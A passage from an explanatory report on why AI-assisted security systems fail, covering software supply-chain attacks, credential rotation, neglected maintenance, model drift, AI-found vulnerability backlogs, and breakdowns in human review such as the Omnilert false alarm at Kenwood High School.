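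A build record is a signed statement, usually produced by the build service, of which source code went into a program, when it was built and on what system. Docker recommends that customers check these records where they exist, because they can expose a file that someone uploaded with a stolen password but never built from the official source. In the LiteLLM case, the attacker had pointed the release process at a different repository, so a record naming the source could have revealed the attack if someone had compared that source with the usual one before installing the release.

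Even an accurate build record depends on the tools used in the build. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine. Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a back door whenever it translates the program that checks users' passwords. It also adds the same secret behaviour to any new copy of the compiler that it translates.

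After that, the attacker can delete the trick from the source code. A reviewer who reads the source of the password program or the compiler will find nothing wrong. The back door survives because each compiler passes it on to the next. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not create entirely themselves, and that reading the source code does not solve the problem.

No security company can write its own compiler, operating system and training software, so every company has to trust some of other people's work. Engineers can reduce that trust by building the same program with two sets of tools from independent makers and comparing the results. A back door that exists in only one set should show up as a difference. The comparison fails if an attacker has compromised both sets, and it is harder to apply to a learned model, because two training runs often produce different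 numbers even when nobody has tampered with them. Thompson's lecture also implies that a vendor could leave an opening without being careless, by using a widely trusted compiler with a hidden back door.

### Pinned versions

Customers can protect themselves from a malicious new release by pinning, which means telling their systems to install only one exact version. In the Trivy attack, teams that had pinned a version label still received malicious code because the attackers redirected the label. If those teams had pinned the file's hash instead, they would have received either the file they had chosen or nothing. NCSC Ireland's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Attack*, a government advisory on the campaign, therefore recommends pinning by hash over pinning by version.

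Docker notes that pinning a file's hash ensures only that the customer gets the same file every time. If the file was malicious when the customer chose it, the customer will keep getting the malicious file.

Pinning also delays legitimate updates. That may be acceptable for a scanner that developers run on their own code, but a malware detector or bot filter must keep up with new threats. A company that pins its detector for six months avoids any malicious update released in that time, but it is also more exposed to new attack techniques that the vendor's real updates would have caught. A reasonable compromise is to pin the program code, which changes slowly, and let signed lists of threats update automatically, although these lists can also cause harm, as CrowdStrike's outage showed.

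### Limited access and a second person

The principle of least privilege gives each person, program and key only the access its task requires. The Trivy and LiteLLM attackers both benefited from tokens that allowed far more. Guidance on protecting such tokens is easy to find. *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in September 2026 two US government agencies completed advice on preventing token theft and misuse.

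Least privilege cannot remove the most dangerous permissions, because somebody has to be able to publish updates. Security software also needs unusually broad access. A malware scanner, for example, will miss any malware in server files it cannot read.

Restricting access can also slow the response to an attack. LiteLLM's staff stopped the malicious release on the Python library by 13:23 UTC, but they did not remove the copies from their other download site until 14:20, because they first had to wake the people with access to it. A company should decide in advance who can withdraw a release at night. It can let more people withdraw updates than publish them, though an intruder with that access could block a legitimate update.

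Requiring a second person's approval is meant to stop one dishonest or deceived employee from publishing a release alone. LiteLLM's relaxed rule required two accounts rather than two people, so an attacker who had stolen both accounts could approve their own work. The earlier rule was stronger because the approving account depended on a device in the office, which a remote intruder could not pick up. Even that protection fails if somebody else can change the rule.

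The second person who approves a code change may also be the attacker. An overworked maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, gave a seemingly helpful volunteer the authority to make releases, and the volunteer used it to plant a back door. An honest reviewer can also approve malicious code that looks harmless. Second-person approval works best when the reviewer has enough time to understand the change and uses an account that the change's author cannot access.

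### Replacing every credential

Once an intruder has stolen one credential, the defenders have to replace all those that the intruder could have reached. Partial success may be worth little, because the intruder needs only one that still works. If the chance of replacing each credential is the same and the omissions are independent, then:

chance of replacing all = (chance of replacing each one)^(number of credentials)

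A team with 100 credentials and a 99% chance of replacing each one has about a 37% chance of replacing them all (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Working more carefully helps, but the team gains more by having fewer credentials and using short-lived ones that expire automatically. Aqua Security is moving away from long-lived tokens partly for this reason.

Docker advises companies to revoke all their old credentials at the same time before issuing new ones. If a team replaces them one at a time, an intruder may use an old credential to steal the new ones. After the October attack, LiteLLM's staff removed all but one member from their GitHub organisation and began revoking every token the company had, including tokens they had no evidence the attacker had taken.

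Revoking all credentials at once can stop a company's own systems, and for a security vendor it may also interrupt the updates that protect its customers. The vendor has to weigh a few hours without new detections against leaving an intruder in control of the update channel. The intruder is usually the greater danger, since one malicious update can disable detection altogether.

Replacing every stolen credential still does not undo what the intruder has already done. OPSSHIELD revoked the stolen update key, but the backdoor remained on its customers' servers until they installed a corrective update. That update could delete the malicious files but could not secure the passwords and keys the attacker had already copied, so OPSSHIELD told customers to replace those as well. The administrators of roughly 2,950 servers therefore faced the same task that the Trivy team had failed to complete.

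## Maintenance left unfunded or undone

The Trivy team did not finish replacing its credentials, which is a maintenance task, but systems also need maintenance for reasons unrelated to intruders. For an AI-controlled security system, maintenance means repairing sensors, patching software, renewing certificates, retraining the model and keeping people who understand how the system works. A certificate is a digital file that one machine uses to prove its identity to another, and it expires on a set date.

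In *AI Maintenance*, Chen and Das (2023) compare maintaining an AI system to looking after a car, with regular inspections, continuous monitoring and repairs. Cameras and cables wear out as car parts do. The numbers in a model file stay the same, but the model still needs maintenance because the world around it changes.

| Neglected work | What goes wrong | What staff notice |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing sensors | A camera sends no pictures | No alerts from that camera |
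| Patching software | A known flaw stays open | Nothing, until an intruder uses it |
| Renewing certificates | Machines stop exchanging data, or traffic passes without inspection | An error message, or fewer alerts |
| Retraining the model | New threats get low scores | Fewer alerts, or more false alarms |
| Keeping people who understand the system | Nobody can explain a change in its behaviour | Nothing, until something breaks |

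### Why silence looks like safety

A dead camera raises no alarm, and neither does a working camera when there is no threat. How much staff can learn from the silence depends on how often the camera normally raises alerts. If alerts arrive at random, then:

chance that a working camera stays silent = e^(−alerts per day × days)

A working camera that averages one alert a day, true or false, has only about a 0.1% chance of staying silent for a week, so a silent week is good evidence that it has failed. A working camera that averages one alert a year has a 92% chance of staying silent for a month. Reducing false alarms therefore makes it harder to notice that a camera has failed.

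Ticong (2026) reports in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* that an AI review of 25 open-source projects found software protections that had been off without any warning to users.

Poor records also hide neglect, because an agency that doesn't know which surveillance towers help it will struggle to notice what it loses when they fail. EFF, a digital rights group critical of border surveillance, recounts a 2017 finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Border Patrol stations in the Rio Grande Valley of Texas had credited one type of tower with helping in 500 cases in six months, though Texas had no towers of that type.

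### Availability and repair time

Availability is the share of time that equipment works. Engineers calculate it from the mean time between failures, here meaning the average time a camera runs before it fails, and the mean repair time:

availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean repair time)

If each camera in a network of 500 fails once for every 365 days of running and a repair takes 2 days, availability is 365 ÷ 367, or 99.5%, and about 3 cameras are out of service at any moment. If a repair takes 90 days, availability drops to 365 ÷ 455, or 80%, and about 99 cameras are out of service, even though they fail at the same rate.

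Repair time has to include the time before anyone notices the failure. If staff discover dead cameras only at a quarterly inspection, a failure goes unnoticed for about 45 days on average. Even with a 2-day repair, availability drops to about 89%, leaving 57 of the 500 cameras out of service.

Availability also limits what a better model can achieve. If only 80% of cameras work, a model that catches 95% of the threats its cameras see will catch only 76% of all threats. Improving the model's catch rate to 99% would raise that total to 79%, while cutting repair time from 90 days to 2 would raise it to 94%. These figures assume that threats are spread evenly across the cameras, but an intruder who knows which cameras are broken can avoid detection much more often.

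### The border towers, October 2024

According to an internal US Border Patrol memo from early October 2024, roughly 150 of 500 cameras on surveillance towers along the Mexican border were not working. KYMA's *30% of U.S. border cameras are broken, according to a memo*, which carries NBC's report, adds that the memo blamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which services and repairs the cameras. The FAA had internal problems meeting the Border Patrol's needs, according to the memo.

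An availability of 70% suggests slow repairs. If each camera worked for a year between failures, repairs would have to take about 156 days on average to leave 30% of the cameras dark. If repairs took 2 days, each camera would have to fail after about five days of working. But this calculation assumes a steady state, and a single fault that disabled many cameras at once could produce the same figure.

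In a letter to the homeland security secretary, Green, Higgins and Bishop (2024) said unnamed sources had told their House of Representatives committee that more than 66% of the cameras in the system's upgrade programme were inoperable and that several towers had been out of service for over a year. They acknowledged the conflict with NBC's much lower figure. Both figures could be right if the upgrade programme accounted for fewer than half of the 500 cameras. In a second letter, Green (2024) raised the possibility that nearly two thirds of all the Border Patrol's remote tower cameras were out, a broader claim than the sources had made. The committee's leaders were Republicans attacking a Democratic administration weeks before an election, but they had asked for the daily availability reports that could have settled the matter. The department had not supplied them by October 31.

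The cameras that failed did not rely on AI. Fox News describes a nearly 15-year-old system that needs dedicated staff to watch the pictures, unlike more than 300 newer towers that use AI to track people and alert agents. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, said the old cameras needed heavy maintenance as they passed the end of their planned life.

Replacing people who watch screens with AI could make failed cameras harder to notice. A guard watching a screen can see it go black, but an agent who only receives alerts may see nothing unusual. The problem will grow as CBP adds towers. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that CBP plans to expand from 803 towers to about 2,300 by 2034, all with autonomous functions. An outage rate of 30% would then put about 690 towers out of service.

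CBP officials told GAO that older towers had become more available since February 2025 because of spare parts and new equipment. They said they had enough money to deploy towers through fiscal year 2028, but maintaining them would cost more than the planned budget.

Skilled staff are also scarce. In fiscal year 2025, eight of the 27 homeland security programmes that GAO reviewed lost at least a fifth of their staff, along with technical expertise. On the Canadian border, CBP added surveillance technology but had trouble hiring the specialists who monitor it, according to GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026).

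### School repairs in Washington, DC

An owner can also neglect equipment because nobody knows who is responsible for repairing it. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *Measures to Combat Gun Violence in DC Public Schools* (2025) examined repair requests from 15 of the city's 117 public schools. Of the 2,590 requests related to safety, 1,305 had stayed open past the 45-day limit. Most concerned doors, locks and lighting.

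FOX 5 DC's *DC Public Schools failing at gun violence prevention* reported that 82% of camera repairs missed the deadline. That is about 13 of only 16 requests, too few to support a general rate. According to the inspectors, officials at the Department of General Services said they did not repair cameras, yet the department had accepted several camera requests, marking some as complete and putting others on hold for funding or procurement. School staff were unsure where to send requests, and some reported that the department had closed jobs without fixing the problem.

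These were ordinary building repairs, not AI failures. But a gun-detecting model would depend on the same cameras, and a repair request wrongly marked "complete" would make the model seem more available than it was.

The department also set the wrong priorities. It had coded only 22 of the 2,590 requests as emergencies and 89% as routine, including a report of a faulty lock on an outside door, labeled a "SECURITY BREACH". When the inspector general recommended alerts for approaching deadlines, the department replied that it already had them for emergencies, which made up less than 1% of the requests.

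### Equifax and the expired certificate

Neglected maintenance at Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, let intruders in and kept them from being detected. In 2017 they stole personal data on about 148 million people. They entered through a flaw in Apache Struts, software for building websites, for which a patch had been available since March 7. Equifax told its staff on March 9 to install the patch within 48 hours, but a 2018 review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the mailing list was out of date and the people responsible for the vulnerable system never received the message.

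The intruders got in on May 13. Equifax had a device to inspect encrypted traffic on that part of its network, but the device's certificate had expired, so it failed open, letting traffic through uninspected and without a warning. This failure did not involve AI, but a learned model that relied on the device would have received no decrypted traffic to score.

Investigators disagree about how long this lasted, but by either account the certificate expired long before the intruders arrived. A 2018 report by the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform says the device had been inactive for 19 months, whereas GAO says the certificate had expired about 10 months before the breach. When staff installed a new certificate on July 29, they noticed suspicious traffic almost immediately.

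The House committee counted at least 324 expired certificates, 79 of them on devices monitoring highly critical parts of the business. So many omissions suggest a mistake in Reason's sense rather than a lapse by an employee who forgot a date, since the company's plan for tracking certificates was inadequate. Lack of money is a poor explanation, because renewing a certificate costs little compared with the inspection device that depends on it.

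### Drift

Drift makes a model less accurate as the world changes, even when every camera works and every certificate is current. Attackers who write malware change their programs to escape detection, which causes missed threats. Makers of harmless software add features that were not in the model's training data, which mostly causes false alarms. Staff are more likely to notice the false alarms than the missed threats.

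Researchers long underestimated drift because they mixed old and new files in their tests, a form of data snooping. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) showed in *TESSERACT* how this inflated results for Android malware detectors. To avoid it, they trained detectors on apps from 2014, tested them month by month on apps from the next two years, and kept malware at a realistic 10% of the total.

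They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are real (precision) with the catch rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate ÷ (precision + catch rate)

Earlier papers had reported scores of up to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, but the three detectors averaged roughly 0.3 to 0.6 over the two-year test. Retraining improved them but required analysts to label new apps.

Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) found in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* that a detector trained on one year of apps fell from an F1 score of 0.99 to 0.76 after six months. They then built a system that chooses which new apps analysts should label for retraining. Compared with the best earlier method, it cut the share of malware missed from 14% to 9% and the false alarm rate from 0.86% to 0.48%. So a team can limit the decline with a modest amount of regular work, but it has to keep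 funding that work.

*LAMDA* (Haque and colleagues, 2025) assembled more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and again found that standard detectors lose accuracy over time. *AURORA* (Herzog and colleagues, 2025) found that even detectors designed to adapt can give unreliable confidence estimates as apps change. This makes retraining harder, because many teams ask analysts to label the files the model is least confident about. If the model misclassifies a new family of malware with high confidence, those files may never reach an analyst.

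These studies concern Android apps, and other systems will lose accuracy at different rates. A camera that reads number plates may lose accuracy slowly until the authorities introduce a new plate design, and then become much less accurate within weeks. Regular tests on recent data are therefore more useful than a fixed retraining schedule.

### Volunteers and shared lists

Much of the software in security systems comes from people the systems' owners have never paid. XZ Utils, the compression program mentioned earlier, depended for years on one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. In 2022, Collin received complaints about slow progress and calls to appoint another maintainer, all from accounts that nobody in the project knew. He replied that XZ Utils was an unpaid hobby project and mentioned long-term mental health problems. By then, a contributor using the name Jia Tan was already sending in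 improvements, and Collin gradually shared control with this contributor.

In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions of XZ Utils containing a back door that could have given an attacker access to many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. The versions had reached mainly test editions of Linux. XZ Utils isn't an AI system, but a malware detector running on an affected server would have depended on a machine that was no longer secure.

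Collin probably met the standard of reasonable care, since Jia Tan had contributed useful work for about two years. It is also hard to blame any one company that used XZ Utils, because each could reasonably think that such a small, widely used program was well maintained. The neglect was collective, because thousands of organisations benefited from the program and none had much reason to pay for its upkeep alone.

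Shared reference data have the same weakness. The CVE list gives each publicly known software flaw a number that vendors, scanners and customers can all use to identify it. MITRE, a non-profit, runs the list mostly with money from the US government. On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment, and some members of the list's board announced a foundation to seek more varied funding.

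The list outlasted that extension. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 entries credited to the AI company Anthropic by November 2026 and put them at roughly 0.5% of the year's total, which implies nearly 90,000 entries. But a list that needs a last-minute extension is a latent condition for every system that uses it. If the list stopped, a program that decides which patches are urgent might show no new flaws instead of reporting an error.

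### Flaws found faster than people fix them

AI has made finding flaws much easier, but someone still has to check each report, then write, test and release a fix. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to an AI model, Mythos, to search for flaws in important software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that by November 2 reviewers had checked 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94% of those they checked. The public ledger then listed 5,087 flaws as disclosed and 217 as fixed.

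Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites VulnCheck's analysis that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded only 15 more fixes. For the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 629 confirmed patches for the 5,087 flaws, or about 12%, up from 4% at the start of the month. Some of that increase may reflect better record-keeping, since projects can fix a flaw weeks before anyone updates the ledger.

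The comparison between findings and fixes also exaggerates the backlog. Most of the 37,966 candidates had not been reviewed externally, and the ledger included 1,654 duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's figures and found part of it unsupported. It also notes that the ledger omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, has a commercial interest in the subject.

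Far more flaws have been confirmed than repaired, and the gap is probably widest where there are no paid staff to make the repairs. Anthropic said in May that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had contained more than five times as many patches as usual. The Next Web reports that Oracle had moved from quarterly to monthly patches, but that open-source projects had by then repaired only 97 of 1,094 confirmed serious flaws. Anthropic acknowledged that fixing flaws was much harder than finding them.

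Software that connects AI models to other systems has similar backlogs. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes flaws that the company Alt Security found in programs built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI assistants to use other software. Developers had fixed the five flaws that the researchers had made public, but had not yet fixed many of the dozens reported privately. Publicity may speed up repairs, although attackers can also use it to find the flaws. Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027, which will put more pressure on maintainers without giving them more working hours for repairs.

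### Is underfunding an error or a choice?

A budget cut can be either, depending on what the person who made it knew and could have found out. Suppose a school district has 100 cameras and pays $60,000 a year for repairs within 2 days. A manager switches to a $20,000 contract with 90-day repairs. If each camera fails once a year, the average number of cameras out of service rises from about 0.5 to 20.

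If the manager did not ask how repair time affected availability, the cut was a mistake. The calculation takes a minute, and reasonable care required it. If owning and running each camera costs $5,000 a year, the district has saved $40,000 on repairs but wasted about $96,000 on cameras that record nothing.

If the manager knew what the cut would do, told the school board, and spent the money on door locks that would protect more children, the cut was a choice. It may still be a bad choice, because knowing about a risk does not make it reasonable to accept, particularly when other people bear it. A manager who knew that the cut would leave every entrance without a camera and hid this from the board would have failed to take reasonable care.

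Real cases are harder to sort because the people who know the risk often do not set the budget. The previous year's edition of GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* describes a $40 million shortfall for running and maintaining the system that processes US customs data. The system's officials expected the shortfall to cause "increased security failures". They planned to pay for the most critical work first and ask for more money, which is what reasonable care would require. Whether the shortfall was an error depends on whether their warning reached the people who could have provided the money, and on what those people gave up by not spending it.

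The evidence suggests several causes for the border camera failures. According to the memo, the FAA's internal problems were to blame, while the later improvement suggests that a lack of spare parts played a role. In Representative Eric Sorensen's *Sorensen Calls for Better Surveillance of the Southern Border* (2024), eight members of Congress asked for working cameras and pointed to their record of funding the technology. If Congress did provide enough money, the problem was how agencies spent it or managed repairs.

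EFF cites a RAND Corporation study that found only "weak" and "inconclusive" evidence that these towers led to more apprehensions. An agency that accepted this finding could reasonably stop repairing the cameras, but it would then need to tell its agents, remove the towers from its plans and cover any important gaps. If it left broken cameras in place while officers still relied on them, it could not defend this as a decision to do without them.

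A written record makes the distinction easier to apply. It should state which equipment or work will lose funding, how many more failures to expect, who accepted the risk and when they will review it. Without one, a later claim that the cut was deliberate is hard to believe, and even an informed choice becomes a latent condition once the people who made it leave.

### When maintenance causes the failure

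Extra maintenance can reduce safety, because every repair changes a working system. The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages both began with routine changes. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the director of national intelligence attributed a November 2026 outage at the US National Security Agency to patching. Organisations were then rushing to fix flaws that AI had found. The attribution alone does not show whether a patch was faulty or staff installed it badly, but maintenance would have caused the outage in either case.

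The risk of an outage grows with the number of updates. If each update has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage, a company that installs 200 a year has about a 63% chance of at least one outage that year. If AI-found flaws raise the number of updates to 1,000, the chance exceeds 99%. Grouping several patches into one tested release reduces the number of updates, but it leaves the flaws found first open for longer and makes it harder to find which patch caused a problem.

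Retraining carries a similar risk. A model retrained on this month's malware may become worse at recognising last year's, and each new batch of labels may introduce errors. A team should test the new model on both old and recent threats and keep the previous version ready to restore.

Systems still need updates, because an unpatched flaw may let an intruder work unnoticed for months, as at Equifax. Operators should spend part of the maintenance budget on testing and on the ability to reverse changes, because some updates will cause outages if the budget covers only installation.

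### Contracts, test signals and retirement dates

The best time to secure money for upkeep is before the purchase, when the buyer can still decline to buy. The contract should specify availability as well as price. If each camera fails once a year, 99% availability requires repairs to take no more than 3.7 days on average, including the time taken to notice the failure. Paying the supplier only for working cameras gives it a reason to repair them quickly. But the buyer has to measure availability itself because, as the Washington schools found, a repair marked as complete may not have happened. A contract also cannot bind a legislature that later refuses to pay.

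Each camera can send a short message every minute, and a monitoring program can alert staff when the messages stop. This detects a dead camera but not one covered by a spider's web, whose electronics still work. To test the whole system, staff can walk past the camera with a marked dummy weapon each month and check that an alert reaches the right person. They have to warn the police first so that nobody mistakes the test for an attack. A program can also list every certificate's expiry date and alert two people several weeks in advance, provided that someone keeps the list of people up to date.

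Scheduled tests can detect drift. Each month, analysts label a sample of recent events and compare the share of threats the model caught with an agreed minimum. If the share falls below that minimum, the team retrains the model. The sample includes events the model scored as harmless, because checking only the alerts would reveal false alarms but not missed threats. Threats are rare, so a random sample of harmless-looking events may contain none, and the team also needs recent examples from outside, such as newly discovered malware.

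When equipment has a retirement date, the owner must replace it, remove it or pay for an extension. A retirement date would have forced a decision about the old border cameras as they passed the end of their planned life. But replacing equipment does not fix poor maintenance. EFF describes a series of border surveillance programmes since 1997, several of which officials replaced under new names after similar failures. In one of them, GAO found that new defects generally appeared faster than contractors fixed the old ones. Old equipment should also stay in service until its replacement works, because retiring it earlier would leave a gap.

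For shared software, the remedy is to pay maintainers and give them help. A second paid maintainer at XZ Utils would have weakened the argument that Collin needed to hand over control to a volunteer. Paying a new maintainer does not prove that they are honest, so projects still need independent review of releases. Companies that use AI to find flaws can also reduce maintainers' work by removing duplicate reports, confirming that each flaw is real and supplying a tested repair. The maintainer must still read the repair and decide whether it is safe to release, and somebody has to fund that time.

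## People who check the system's decisions

A maintainer who reads an AI-written repair before releasing it is doing human review. Vendors and officials offer this safeguard more often than any other, and some laws require it. Human review is attractive because a person who checks the final decision could in principle catch the effects of bad data, bugs, tampering and neglect. In practice, how much reviewers catch depends on the conditions they work under.

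### What a reviewer needs

Time is the easiest condition to calculate. The invented system with its 1,000 false alarms raises about 1,010 alerts per million events. If a million events arrive each day and one analyst reviews the alerts in an eight-hour shift, each alert gets about 28 seconds. Spending two minutes on each alert would take about 34 hours a day, more than four analysts can cover in eight-hour shifts.

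Reviewers also need information that the machine lacks. According to documents cited in Gizmodo's *School’s AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*, more than 85% of the alerts from Evolv's weapons-detection scanners at Jacobi Medical Center, a New York hospital, were false, and another 14% concerned law enforcement officers. A scanner that flags an officer's gun has detected it correctly, but only someone who recognises the officer can tell that it is not a threat. A reviewer who sees only the image the model has already scored lacks this kind of additional information.

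Reviewers need the authority to overrule the system in practice as well as in policy. If guards have to justify every alert they cancel but none that they confirm, they will soon confirm nearly all of them.

When a reviewer overrules the system, the decision has no effect until it reaches the people or software acting on the alert. If the response is automatic, software can pass on the decision. For example, an analyst can click "cancel" to stop the system from disconnecting a laptop. Passing on the decision is harder when the alert has already gone to people's phones.

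### Kenwood High School, October 20, 2025

Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland introduced Omnilert, which searches pictures from existing school cameras for guns, in 2023. Matthews (2026) writes in *What is Omnilalert?* that monitoring staff at the company, also called Omnilert, review alerts above a set threshold before passing them to the schools. According to the district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), its central safety staff then validate or cancel each alert, and only they are supposed to call the police. Principals and other staff receive the same messages "for awareness purposes".

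On the evening of October 20, 2025, 16-year-old student Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos.

Omnilert issued an alert at 7:04 p.m., after its staff had looked at the images and forwarded them. Between 7:05 and 7:06, a safety manager, a facilitator from the county police and the school system's head of safety examined the alert, found no threat and cancelled it. Human review had worked as intended up to this point.

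The principal had received the alert as a text message, followed the link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the student's hand. The cancellation also came as a text message, but the principal did not notice it. At 7:17, eleven minutes after the cancellation, the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, that officer called the local precinct.

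The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that police pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him, bent him over the hood of a car and searched him. They found the Doritos bag. The principal learned of the cancellation only after speaking to police who had already cleared the school grounds.

The reviewers had enough time, could see that there was no gun and had the authority to cancel the alert. The failure was in communication. An uncertain alert about an object became a report of an armed person, even though a reviewer from the patrol officers' own department had helped to reject the alert 17 minutes before the officers arrived.

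### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education published its investigation in November 2025. The Baltimore Banner reported that 15 people had received the Kenwood notification, five from the school system and ten from the police. Each extra recipient is another person who might miss a cancellation:

chance that someone misses it = 1 − (1 − chance for each person)^(number of people)

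If each recipient has a 1% chance of missing the message, the chance that at least one misses it is about 14% with 15 recipients and 3% with three. The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts.

The message format was a latent condition. Investigators found that anyone who zoomed in on the image on a phone could overlook the cancellation text, so they recommended the Omnilert app, which shows the alert the same way to every user. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports the finding that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

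Officials told the investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but no one produced attendance logs. The investigators found that there were only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training. The principal's error is therefore hard to classify. It was a slip if the principal knew the procedure and overlooked a message. If the principal had never learned that the alerts were for awareness only, calling an officer was a mistake, and much of the fault would lie with whoever failed to provide the training. The principal did try to reach the safety staff, which suggests some knowledge of the procedure.

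The family suspected racial bias, since Allen is Black. The inspector general found none and pointed out that the software does not consider race. But a model can make more errors about one group without receiving race as an input, so comparing false alarm rates between racial groups would be better evidence.

The school system said it would adopt the recommendations. It retrained all administrators that November, and the police reminded school resource officers of the after-hours procedure. According to The Baltimore Banner, school officials and an Omnilert spokesperson had said in October that the technology worked as intended. The detector did, since its job is to flag possible guns for people to check. But the messages relaying the reviewers' decisions did not work, and such messages are part of any product that depends on review.

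On November 17, 2026, Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers. Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools*, quotes their accusation that officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The cancellation at 7:06 is evidence against the broadest version of that claim, because staff followed an existing protocol. It does not answer the narrower complaint that nothing stopped a cancelled alert from reaching the police as an active threat, a weakness the inspector general also found. The students want damages and a court order stopping the use of Omnilert until there are adequate checks and training.

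They also allege that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false. According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools required a call to the police. Out of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would reach the schools and fewer than four would lead to a call. Some of the alerts that didn't require a call were for replica guns or other objects that deserved a look, so not all of them were errors.

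According to the lawsuit, the software gave the Kenwood image a 90% probability of showing a firearm. The record of police calls suggests that far fewer such alerts involve a gun than the nine in ten a reader would naturally expect, unless most alerts that reached the schools had much lower scores.

### Nashville, January 2025

Nine months before the Kenwood incident, a 17-year-old took a handgun into the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, and then shot himself. The school had Omnilert, but it raised no alert before the shooting. A district spokesman attributed this to the cameras' positions. The company's chief executive told Gizmodo that the weapon had not been visible to the cameras, and that this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized". The system did detect the guns of police officers who arrived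 later.

Reviewers at Antioch received nothing to check, so none of them made an error. People who check only alerts can remove false alarms, but they cannot recover a threat the detector missed, and they can add to the missed threats by rejecting correct alerts. If a detector catches 99% of threats and its reviewers confirm 90% of those, the system acts on about 89% of all threats.

In May 2026, an injured student sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system, alleging that Omnilert had not properly disclosed how camera placement, lighting and distance limit it. No court has confirmed the allegation. If the district knew that the cafeteria had blind spots, it could have covered them or put a guard there, but it had no reason to do either if it believed the coverage was complete.

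Owners tend to raise a detector's sensitivity after it misses a threat, which gives reviewers more to do. According to Gizmodo, a school district in Utica, New York, raised the sensitivity of its Evolv scanners after they missed a knife later used in a stabbing. The rate of false alarms doubled, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. At Antioch, higher sensitivity would also have given reviewers more work, but it would not have revealed the gun, which was out of view of every camera.

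### Wrongful arrests after face matches

A face-matching system compares a picture of a suspect with a gallery of known faces and returns the most similar ones. Police departments generally describe the result as a lead for an officer to investigate, which makes that officer the reviewer. As of June 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union, a legal advocacy group, had counted 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States after an incorrect match (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026). The true number is probably higher, because an arrested person may never learn that police used the software.

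One of the 15 is Robert Dillon, whom police arrested in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Officers had run grainy surveillance pictures through a face-matching system, which identified Dillon as a match. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, they obtained a warrant based on that match and the statement of a restaurant employee who had picked his photograph from a lineup.

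The officers had evidence that suggested Dillon was not the suspect. The ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* lists facts missing from the warrant application: the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant, but Dillon lived five hours away and had told police he had never been to the city. A search of number-plate records had also found no sign of his car near the restaurant. The ACLU represents Dillon, and the police can dispute its account in court. If it is accurate, the officers had better information than was available to the system, and the time and authority to act on it, but did not do so.

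The employee's choice depended on the same resemblance as the software's match, so it was not independent confirmation. If one innocent person in a million looks enough like the suspect to mislead the software, a gallery of 10 million faces will contain ten such people. A witness shown one of them in a photo lineup with people who look less like the suspect will tend to choose the lookalike. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* attributes at least seven of the arrests to lineups of this kind. In others, the only confirmation was an officer's comparison of the two pictures. Checking where the person was at the time of the crime would have provided evidence that did not depend on their face.

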